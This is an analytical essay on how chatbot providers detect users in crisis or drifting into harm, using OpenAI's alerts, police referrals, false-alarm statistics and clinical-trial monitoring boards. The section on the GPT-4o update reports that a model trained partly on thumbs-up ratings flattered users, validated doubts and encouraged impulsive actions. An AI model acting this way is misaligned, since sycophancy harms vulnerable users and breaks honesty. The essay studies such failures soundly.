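Trained staff review flagged material in context before a company takes its strongest measures. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to a more detailed investigation. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

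### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users choose in advance someone OpenAI can notify if the user seems to be in danger. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

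A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or in the app. The message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and advice on how to talk about it. It includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, but has not published how often it meets that target, how many notices it has sent or how many were mistaken.

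The design protects the user's privacy and gives them a chance to speak up first. A warning could also teach some people to keep their worst thoughts out of the chat, but there is no evidence either way yet.

The feature also depends on the user having someone to nominate. Users who have gradually lost touch with friends are less likely to have such a person, even though they are more likely than most to need the notice. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature works only on personal accounts, so it does not cover someone who confides in ChatGPT through a work or university account.

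Having a trusted contact would not have helped Allan Brooks during his month of delusional conversations with ChatGPT, because the contact would have been notified only if Brooks had also talked about harming himself.

### Did the warnings reach parents?

Trusted Contact extends a system that OpenAI introduced for teenagers in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the chats, but they can receive an alert in rare, high-risk cases. The alerts now cover eating disorders as well as suicide, self-harm and violence.

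To test them, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new accounts for fictional teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. The tests lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. One supposed 14-year-old repeatedly asked for a plan to end her life. The parents' accounts received no alerts.

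According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the Institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours first, and updated a help page to mention this. The Institute found that some of its links were less than three hours old during testing and others were older. The delay may therefore explain some of the missing alerts, but not those from the older links.

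In separate tests lasting weeks, the Institute did receive alerts. One account sent 990 prompts before OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. Another account sent 450 prompts after the launch, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. That account also triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic.

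The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. If so, the system would respond to a build-up of risk that a classifier reading single messages would miss, but it would not catch a sudden crisis in a teenager who had previously used ChatGPT only for homework.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The four alerts came from 792 crisis-level prompts, or about one in 200. If the new accounts had sent 400 such prompts between them, we would expect two alerts at that rate, and there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none even if account history made no difference. The new accounts were also on the free tier, whereas all four alerts came from paid accounts. A better test would send the same messages on the same day from old and new accounts of the same type.

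Whichever explanation is right, parents can't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The alerts that did arrive did not include the time of the conversation that triggered them, and the system did not repeat them as the testers continued. By comparison, the Institute found that explicit disclosures in AI mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

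ChatGPT also failed to offer help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for a crisis referral. Fried reports that OpenAI replied by citing its own, larger data, which showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period. But that number could have risen because more teenagers were in crisis, even if ChatGPT was still missing the same share of them.

The Institute did not measure how well its raters agreed. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which, if anything, gives it a reason to be lenient.

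### The people who read the flagged chats

A person must approve every notice to a trusted contact, so the number of reviewers limits how many users the system can help. In 2025, OpenAI described the people who handled threats to others as a "small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

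A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. If an automated system flagged one in 100,000 of a billion weekly users, reviewers would have 10,000 cases a week. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours of reading, or more than 40 people working full time. Reviewing every case within an hour of its flag would take more people, because flags also arrive at night and in bursts.

Slow drift would take far longer to review than a crisis. A reviewer can often judge an explicit suicide threat from a page of text, but Brooks's million-word transcripts would take well over 60 hours to read at an ordinary pace. No company could do that for thousands of users, so reviewers would have to rely on a chart of scores and a few sample conversations, and their decisions would depend on how accurate the scores were.

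People also read ChatGPT conversations for a reason unrelated to safety alerts. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that workers read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. We can't assume that these workers are also watching for users in trouble.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law, writes that automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios.

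OpenAI staff considered telling the police at the time but decided against it, the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided not to, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company judged that the account did not meet it. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

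Better detection would not have changed this. The automated system worked and people read the result, but they disagreed about what it justified. We also cannot tell from this one case how many other accounts looked just as worrying that June but belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

The shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban, according to CIPPIC. A monitor that links sessions by account loses the user's history when a banned user opens a new account. The ban, the strongest measure OpenAI took against the user, may therefore also have made later warning signs harder to connect.

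Later that February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had loosened its criteria for going to the police. It explained that a user could pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

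The change applies to violence against others. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September. That is roughly one for every five million weekly users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not disclose the number for any earlier quarter, the countries involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

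OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and a farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That means he was arrested in June, so his referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI counted from July.

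The Brazilian conversations took place over two months, which makes the case closer to gradual drift than most. The man's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators could not tell whether ChatGPT had tried to talk him out of the idea or had encouraged it.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. As Rijo notes, it has not committed to particular measures, such as referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. It does publish exact counts of government requests for user data. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

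## What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold lie?

The more readily a provider acts on alarms, the more often it will intervene with users who are fine. How often this happens depends largely on how rare real problems are.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are in serious trouble, a base rate of 0.1%. The provider's detector flags 90% of the people in trouble (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It finds 900 of the 1,000, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, which adds 9,990 false alarms. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low even though the detector is very good, because people who are fine outnumber people in trouble by 999 to one.

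### How common is a crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. These still appear to be the latest such figures from a large provider. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* relied on them in September 2026. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) applied the figure for suicidal planning to all chatbots and noted that Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini by May.

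At a base rate of 0.15%, 12% of the detector's alarms would be correct, and at 0.07%, 6% would be. The example's 0.1% lies between these rates, so it is realistic for a crisis that becomes visible within a week. OpenAI has not published a base rate for harm that builds up over months.

OpenAI's estimates also depend on a detector. If the company had counted every user flagged by a detector with 99% specificity, it would have reported about 1% even if nobody had been psychotic. To get 0.07%, its method must wrongly count fewer than about one healthy user in 1,400. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly.

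### Detectors in practice

Real models for predicting rare psychiatric outcomes can be much worse than the one in the example. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* tested a model that used health records to predict suicidal behavior in people with multiple sclerosis. Of 7,560 patients, 52 later showed such behavior. At 99% specificity, the model found one of the 52. To find 47, it also had to flag 3,914 patients who did not show such behavior, more than half of that group.

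The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It is how many times more likely the detector is to flag someone in trouble than someone who is fine. The example detector has a ratio of 90. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of many such models, found ratios of 6 to 10. Multiplying the odds of trouble before an alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it, so we can calculate the share of alarms that are correct for any base rate.

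| Base rate | Correct alarms, ratio of 10 | Correct alarms, ratio of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 0.15% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 2% | 17% | 65% |
| 16% | 66% | 94% |

The last two base rates are the review's one-year figures for suicide and self-harm among people discharged from hospital after treatment for self-harm. A model that is nearly useless for screening the public can be useful in that group.

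The base rate also helped the best system in the eRisk competition, where 11% of the people had depression. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, only about 2.5% of its alerts would be correct, instead of 77%.

Predictions also become less reliable as the period they cover gets shorter. *Suicide risk assessment* models patients who have recently left psychiatric care. Over a year, there are about 77 false positives for each correct prediction of suicide. Over a single day, there are 4,600 or more, because a patient who dies three months later counts as a false positive for that day. A provider will therefore be right more often if it uses an alarm to mean "this relationship needs attention in the next few months" than if it uses it to mean "this person is in danger tonight". A police referral for an "imminent" risk requires the second, less reliable kind of prediction.

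### When every session is a test

A monitor for gradual drift repeats its test after every session. The CUSUM used for Tom raises a false alarm roughly once every 930 sessions, its average run length. At that rate, monitoring 100 million users with one session a day would produce about 107,500 false alarms daily. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take almost 18,000 hours a day.

Suppose one user in 1,000 begins a harmful drift each year. Among 100 million users, that is about 270 people a day. Even if the monitor eventually caught all of them, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct.

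By a standard approximation, raising the CUSUM's threshold from 5 to about 12 would reduce false alarms to one per million sessions, or 100 a day. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms would then be correct. But the monitor would detect drift more slowly. It would take about 24 sessions instead of 10 to detect a drift of one standard deviation, and about 170 instead of 38 to detect a drift of half a standard deviation.

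However, this removes only the alarms that arise by chance. If one user in 100 each year changes in a lasting but harmless way, for example after a bereavement or because of an absorbing new hobby, the monitor will raise about 2,700 more alarms a day. The share of correct alarms then falls back to about 9%. Waiting for stronger evidence of change won't remove these alarms, because the users really have changed. Correlation between sessions would also add more alarms that arise by chance.

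### What each mistake costs

The mildest false alarm produces a patronizing reply. When OpenAI began testing a system that switched emotional messages to a more careful model, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged users' "strong reactions" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, so each mistake was minor. Users were indifferent to OpenAI's safety summaries in everyday chats, which suggests that more careful replies need not annoy many people.

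More seriously, false alarms may lead users to stop confiding in the chatbot. Someone who receives a hotline number after making a dark joke may stop making such jokes and stop mentioning what was behind them. For some people, the chatbot is the only confidant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have received help before she died, or she might have told nobody at all.

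When a provider notifies a user's relative, it can't take back what it reveals. This could be most harmful for a teenager whose distress is about her parents. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, OpenAI warns that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

A mistaken police referral can lead to a frightening visit, a search or detention. The Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported to the police spent 54 days in custody. He denied guilt, but that doesn't establish that the referral was wrong. Outsiders don't have the outcomes of OpenAI's referrals, so they can't calculate what share were correct. There is also little evidence about how police visits prompted by a chatbot affect the people visited.

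A missed case can do far more harm than a false alarm. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people and injured 27. Afterwards, OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

A late alarm can allow some of the same harm as a missed one. If a chatbot is affirming a user's delusion every evening, raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 12 delays the alarm by about two weeks. By the time it sounds, the user may have quit a job or ended a friendship.

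### Alarm fatigue

False alarms can also cause people to miss real cases. Hospital staff with alarm fatigue become desensitized to alarms and respond slowly or not at all. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80% of which need no action. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that 80–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff silencing, disabling or ignoring the devices.

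Estimates of how many hospital alarms are valid vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% false, and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since an alarm can correctly detect a low heart rate that returns to normal before anyone reaches the bed. The same problem arises when a drift monitor flags the bereaved user, whose change in behavior may be real but temporary.

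According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 93% of nurses in one study thought alarm fatigue could lead staff to mute or ignore alarms. This survey of opinion doesn't show how many emergencies nurses miss. But the problem could easily be worse for people who review chats. A nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, whereas a reviewer may have to read months of conversation.

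Suppose the provider in the first example lowers its threshold. The detector now flags 950 people in trouble instead of 900, but false alarms double to about 20,000. If the extra work reduces the share of flagged real cases that reviewers recognize from 90% to 80%, they will recognize 760 people instead of 810, so fewer people will get help.

### A rule for choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability that a user needs a particular response. If the provider responds, it has a 1 − p chance of making a mistake that costs C_false. If it does nothing, it has a p chance of making a mistake that costs C_missed. Responding has the lower expected cost when

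p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

C_false is how much worse it is to respond to someone who is fine than to leave them alone. C_missed is how much worse it is to do nothing for someone in trouble than to respond, so it counts only the harm that a response would have prevented. If a hotline message saves one life for every thousand people in danger who receive it, C_missed is a thousandth of a life for each person in danger who doesn't.

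The table uses invented costs to show how much the threshold depends on the response.

| Response | C_false | C_missed | Respond if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Notice to a trusted contact | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Police referral | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

Under these assumptions, an alarm with an 8% chance of being correct justifies a gentler reply, but falls just short of justifying a notice to a contact and far short of justifying a police referral. Someone who thought a referral prevented ten times as much harm would lower the police threshold to 9%. The formula doesn't settle such disagreements, but using it requires people to state what they think a response achieves.

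Health economists have estimated thresholds for mild responses. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an analysis of American primary care that assumed a model with 95% specificity. A phone call with help in making a safety plan was cost-effective if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, which allows about 124 false alarms for each correct one. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes more resources, the required share was 1.7%. A detector can therefore be worth using even if 92% of its alarms are false, at least if the response is a phone call. An AI provider can't simply adopt these figures, though, because a call from a patient's own clinic is less intrusive than a message from a software company to a user's sister.

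The rule also applies to each user's own probability, which can differ greatly from the average. If 8% of alarms are correct, the flagged users could include a few hundred people with a 60% chance of being in trouble and thousands with a chance below 5%. The same response to all of them would be too weak for some and too intrusive for others. To tell them apart, a provider needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the users it gives a 10% chance are in trouble.

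Such precision may not be possible. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) cites a review of 35 suicide prediction studies that rated every one as having either a high risk of bias or insufficient accuracy. The accuracy targets were only 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A provider should therefore be wary of any policy that depends on distinguishing an 8% chance from a 9% chance.

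### Checking twice

In a two-stage review, an inexpensive detector selects cases and a slower, more careful check decides which are real. OpenAI, for instance, has trained staff review automated flags. In the example, suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the 900 real cases and correctly dismiss 95% of the 9,990 false alarms. They would confirm 810 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. They would also dismiss 90 real cases that the detector had caught, lowering overall sensitivity from 90% to 81%.

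The calculation depends on reviewers not repeating the detector's mistakes. If both misread a novelist's dark dialogue as her own thoughts, the second check adds little. If reviewers dismissed only 70% of the false alarms, about 3,000 would remain, and 21% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Even experts disagree about such material. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether its model's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

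The best second check brings in new information. For a possible crisis, ChatGPT could ask the user directly. For slow drift, the provider could start a second chart and wait ten more sessions, which would remove many chance alarms without anyone reading a message. That wait would be reckless if the user had mentioned a plan for suicide.

Improving the first stage also reduces the reviewers' work. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that in an initial evaluation, the tool found nearly as many abuse images as before while sending 48% fewer images to reviewers. The share of those images that were abusive roughly doubled, as expected when nearly as many real cases are spread over about half as many flags. Drift will be harder to identify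 because it develops over many conversations, while a reviewer can often recognize an abusive image from the image alone.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

Instead of fixing the error rate for each user, a provider can limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of its alarms that come from users without drift. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each user, the provider calculates a p-value, which is the chance of seeing scores at least this extreme if there is no drift. It ranks the users from the smallest p-value to the largest and takes the longest list whose last p-value is no greater than

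permitted rate × length of list / number of users

If up to 20% of flagged users may be false alarms, flagging 500 out of a million users requires each of the 500 to have a p-value of 0.0001 or less. A million users without drift would produce about 100 values that small by chance, which is 20% of the 500 flagged.

If many users really are drifting, the procedure allows a longer list and a looser cutoff. By contrast, keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5% would usually require a p-value cutoff of 0.00000005, which would miss most gradual drift. A similar procedure works for e-processes and remains valid even if users' scores are related, for example because a news story upset many of them at once. With that procedure, the imaginary $1 for each user on a list of 500 would have to reach $10,000.

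These procedures count every real change as a correct discovery. If 400 of the 500 people flagged have truly changed but half of those changes are harmless, 300 of the alarms are false in the sense that matters to users. A provider would need people to check a random sample of alarms to estimate the true share of false ones.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Some people would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian AI minister Evan Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", BetaKit reports.

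A false alarm may also identify someone who needs help. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* (Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski, 2023) presents evidence from Norwegian adolescents that people whom a model wrongly classifies as having attempted suicide may be at higher risk. If so, mistakenly offering them support does little harm and might even help them. This argument doesn't extend to police referrals, because being unhappy doesn't make someone likely to kill.

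Critics of wide monitoring doubt that it can identify the people at risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, discuss a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that mental health services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care instead of basing care on risk scores. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to make its replies safe for everyone. This needs no threshold and exposes nobody, so a provider should do it whatever else it does. But safe replies may not be enough for someone who urgently needs another person to intervene.

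The internet law professor Michael Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees little difference with chatbots. The sociologist Mike Zajko added that police often lack the expertise to evaluate such material, including messages from people with mental health problems. The Tyee (2026) argues that the response to Tumbler Ridge should be to regulate AI systems, not to make surveillance of users more efficient.

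Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different responses to an alarm in mind. The case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when the response is a gentle reply or an offer of help, and the objections are strongest when it is a police report. Someone who follows the cost rule can accept both arguments.

People who know about the monitoring may keep quiet about their troubles and never trigger an alarm. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users in trouble who write about it, but 200 out of 1,000 such users stop writing about it. The detector then finds at most 720 people instead of 900, and the 200 also lose the supportive reply they would have received without monitoring. To make up for that loss, each of those alerts would have to do at least 28% as much good as an ordinary supportive reply.

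No one knows how many people would keep quiet. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to nominate a trusted contact, and that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. But participants in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. These participants already belonged to peer support groups, so they may be unusually willing to involve other people. They were also discussing an alert they would choose for themselves, and they might feel differently about one a company imposed.

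A large provider could measure the deterrent effect by randomly varying how prominently it explains its monitoring. With a million users in each group and OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 1,500 people given the less prominent explanation would disclose suicidal planning in a week. If the more prominent explanation reduced this by a tenth, the difference of 150 would be nearly three times the typical chance variation.

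## Who should see the results and decide to act?

When a provider compares groups of users, it may find that one of its own features is doing harm. The people who built the feature will often see this first, and they have every reason to hope the result is due to chance. Medical researchers faced the same problem. In 1967, outside experts advised the US National Heart Institute that someone had to check a trial's results as they came in, but that the people running the trial could not be fully objective about them. The experts recommended a formal committee for the job, now usually called a data monitoring committee or a data and safety monitoring board.

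The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, explains how these committees work in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA still listed this update to its guidance as a draft in July 2026, so the final version is still *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Both contain nonbinding recommendations. FDA regulations require a committee only for emergency trials that enroll people without their consent.

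### How a trial committee works

The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee's members. The FDA's 2006 guidance allows as few as three. Most are doctors who specialize in the condition, and at least one is a biostatistician. Committees for high-risk trials may include an ethicist, and some committees include a person with the disease or a close relative. Under the 2024 draft, sponsors should also consider including someone with expertise in informatics and technology.

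Members can accept payment for their committee work, but should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with well-known strong views on the treatment. But it warns against applying these rules too rigidly, because the researchers who know most about a subject have usually worked with some of the companies in the field.

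The committee and the sponsor agree on a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, when it will meet, which data it will receive, who may attend, what it may recommend, and the statistical rules for stopping the trial early. Settling these in advance makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit the results.

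Reports to the committee usually have two parts. The open part, which the sponsor can read, covers matters such as enrollment and dropouts for the trial as a whole. The closed part compares outcomes between the treatment groups. A statistician independent of the sponsor prepares it, and normally only that statistician and the committee see it. Labeling the groups "A" and "B" doesn't make the closed part safe to share, because a large difference could reveal which group is which. A doctor who knew that one treatment was ahead might recruit different patients or watch them more closely, which would bias the rest of the trial.

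The committee needs to see benefits as well as harms, because the acceptable level of risk depends on how well the drug works. After most meetings it recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding a group at higher risk, telling participants about a new danger, pausing enrollment or stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision.

The FDA strongly recommends a committee when participants are at risk of serious illness or death. Comparing groups is especially important if the harm also occurs without the treatment. One heart attack in an elderly patient is little evidence that the drug is harmful, but there may be strong evidence if heart attacks are more common in the treated group. Suicidal crises in chatbot users are similar, because some users would have had one without the chatbot.

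### The hormone trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research program, tested whether hormone pills could prevent disease in women after menopause. Many people already believed they could. In observational studies, women who took hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. The trial tested the combination of estrogen and progestin most widely used in the country, so it is a better parallel for a chatbot than a trial of a new drug would be.

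*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes a trial in which 40 clinics randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a pill containing both hormones or a placebo. The investigators planned to follow the women for 8.5 years.

*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) explains how the monitoring board arrived at its rules. Statisticians presented the board members with invented results, some better than expected and some worse, and asked whether they would stop the trial. Their answers depended mostly on heart disease, which the hormones were supposed to prevent, and breast cancer, which the researchers feared they might cause.

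The final plan called for an analysis every six months with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. It allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. Because the board was watching seven outcomes besides breast cancer for harm, it set stricter harm boundaries for those seven.

The board would consider stopping the trial for harm only if the results crossed one of these boundaries and a global index also suggested harm, with a z below −1. The index recorded the first time a woman had any of the listed diseases or died of another cause.

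The table gives some of the results up to February 28, 2002. A negative z means that women on the pill did worse.

| Outcome | Pill (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Weighted z | Unweighted z | Harm boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | −3.19 | −2.05 | −2.32 |
| Coronary heart disease | 160 | 119 | −1.23 | −2.09 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | −2.33 | −2.41 | −3.25 |
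| Pulmonary embolism | 66 | 31 | −2.17 | −3.23 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 2.73 | 2.51 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 1.89 | 2.20 | −3.25 |
| Global index | 713 | 592 | −1.62 | −2.38 | −1.00 |

The plan used the weighted z, which gave early differences in cancer rates little weight because the researchers expected hormones to affect cancer slowly. A difference two years after women joined counted a fifth as much as one after ten years. On this measure, breast cancer was well past its boundary and the global index supported stopping.

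The statisticians saw this in early April, about eight weeks before the board's next meeting. They repeated the analysis with two more months of data to check that it wasn't a chance result. The breast cancer z was −2.92, still past the boundary. On May 31, the board recommended stopping the trial. The director of the institute that sponsored it attended the meeting and accepted the recommendation. The results appeared in a medical journal in mid-July, and the program wrote to all 27,000 women in its two hormone trials.

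The risk to any one woman was small. For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were 8 more cases of breast cancer, 7 more of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more pulmonary embolisms, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The global index rose by 19 events, so over the average follow-up of 5.2 years, about one more woman in every hundred had a serious event. The pill had no clear effect on the overall death rate.

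### Why the boundary is only a guide

If the plan had given every case equal weight, no single disease would have crossed its boundary that February. Breast cancer would have been at −2.05 instead of −3.19, and pulmonary embolism would have missed its boundary by 0.02. With the same data, a board that simply obeyed its boundaries would therefore have had grounds to stop under one reasonable plan but not under another.

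In 1998, another trial found that the same hormones raised the risk of heart disease in the first year among women who already had it. The plan for the Women's Health Initiative was poor at detecting such an effect because it gave early differences very little weight, so the board asked for unweighted results as well. By early 2000, these suggested more heart disease, strokes and blood clots soon after women started the pill, although no individual disease had crossed its boundary. The board had the participants told about the risk, and told again in 2001.

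*Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trials' monitoring board spent several years deliberating over unexpected heart risks. An AI provider could make a similar mistake by assuming that dependence takes months to develop and discounting any difference in the first few weeks.

The program's second hormone trial, which tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women, ended without crossing a boundary. By August 2003, there had been 144 strokes among women taking estrogen and 106 among those on placebo. The weighted z was −2.54, and the boundary was −2.79. The global index had 623 events in each group. The board couldn't agree whether to continue. The sponsor had a separate committee review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004 because estrogen raised the risk of stroke and was not preventing heart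 disease.

A committee may have good reason to continue a trial despite a worrying trend. The FDA notes that if a drug seems to be working, it may be worth measuring a possible harm more precisely before deciding whether the benefit outweighs it.

Relying on judgment is also risky, because members who can change the rules after seeing the results can convince themselves of a false finding. Anderson and colleagues write that the hormone board accepted the unweighted analysis because safety and evidence from outside the trial justified it. The board did not adopt proposals to redefine the monitored outcomes, which came mainly from patterns within the trial, because doing so would probably have increased the risk of a false finding.

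### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI had no such committee when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the decision went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company then tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which version they preferred and how much they used it. Because user ratings were part of both the training and the test, a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on the test.

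Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company's release process had no test for flattery and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. When OpenAI had to choose, it relied on the favorable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It did not report measuring how many people were harmed.

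A committee could not have responded faster than OpenAI's staff did, and it might not have prevented the release either. With a charter that listed only user ratings and time spent, it would have seen the same favorable results and probably recommended going ahead. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users can prefer an AI that makes their real-world interactions less satisfying, so which outcomes a committee reviews can matter more than who sits on it.

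The update was also so flattering that people noticed within days. A milder version might have stayed in use for months, and a committee that reviewed outcomes after eight weeks or six months would then have been much more useful.

### A committee for a chatbot

A provider could appoint seven people. Two would be clinicians, one with experience of psychosis and the other of addiction or dependence. Another three would be a biostatistician who knew how to analyze data repeatedly, a machine learning researcher who understood how memory and model updates work, and an ethicist. The last two would be someone whom a chatbot had harmed, or a close relative of such a person, and a long-term user who was happy with the product. Neither of these two should be a prominent campaigner. None of the seven should own shares in the provider or a competitor, or consult for either.

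Before the first real results arrive, the provider would give the members invented results, as the hormone trial's statisticians did. These might show that memory makes the average user slightly less lonely but causes one more person in 2,000 to become severely dependent. If the members disagree about what to do, they should find out before they know which answer would please the provider.

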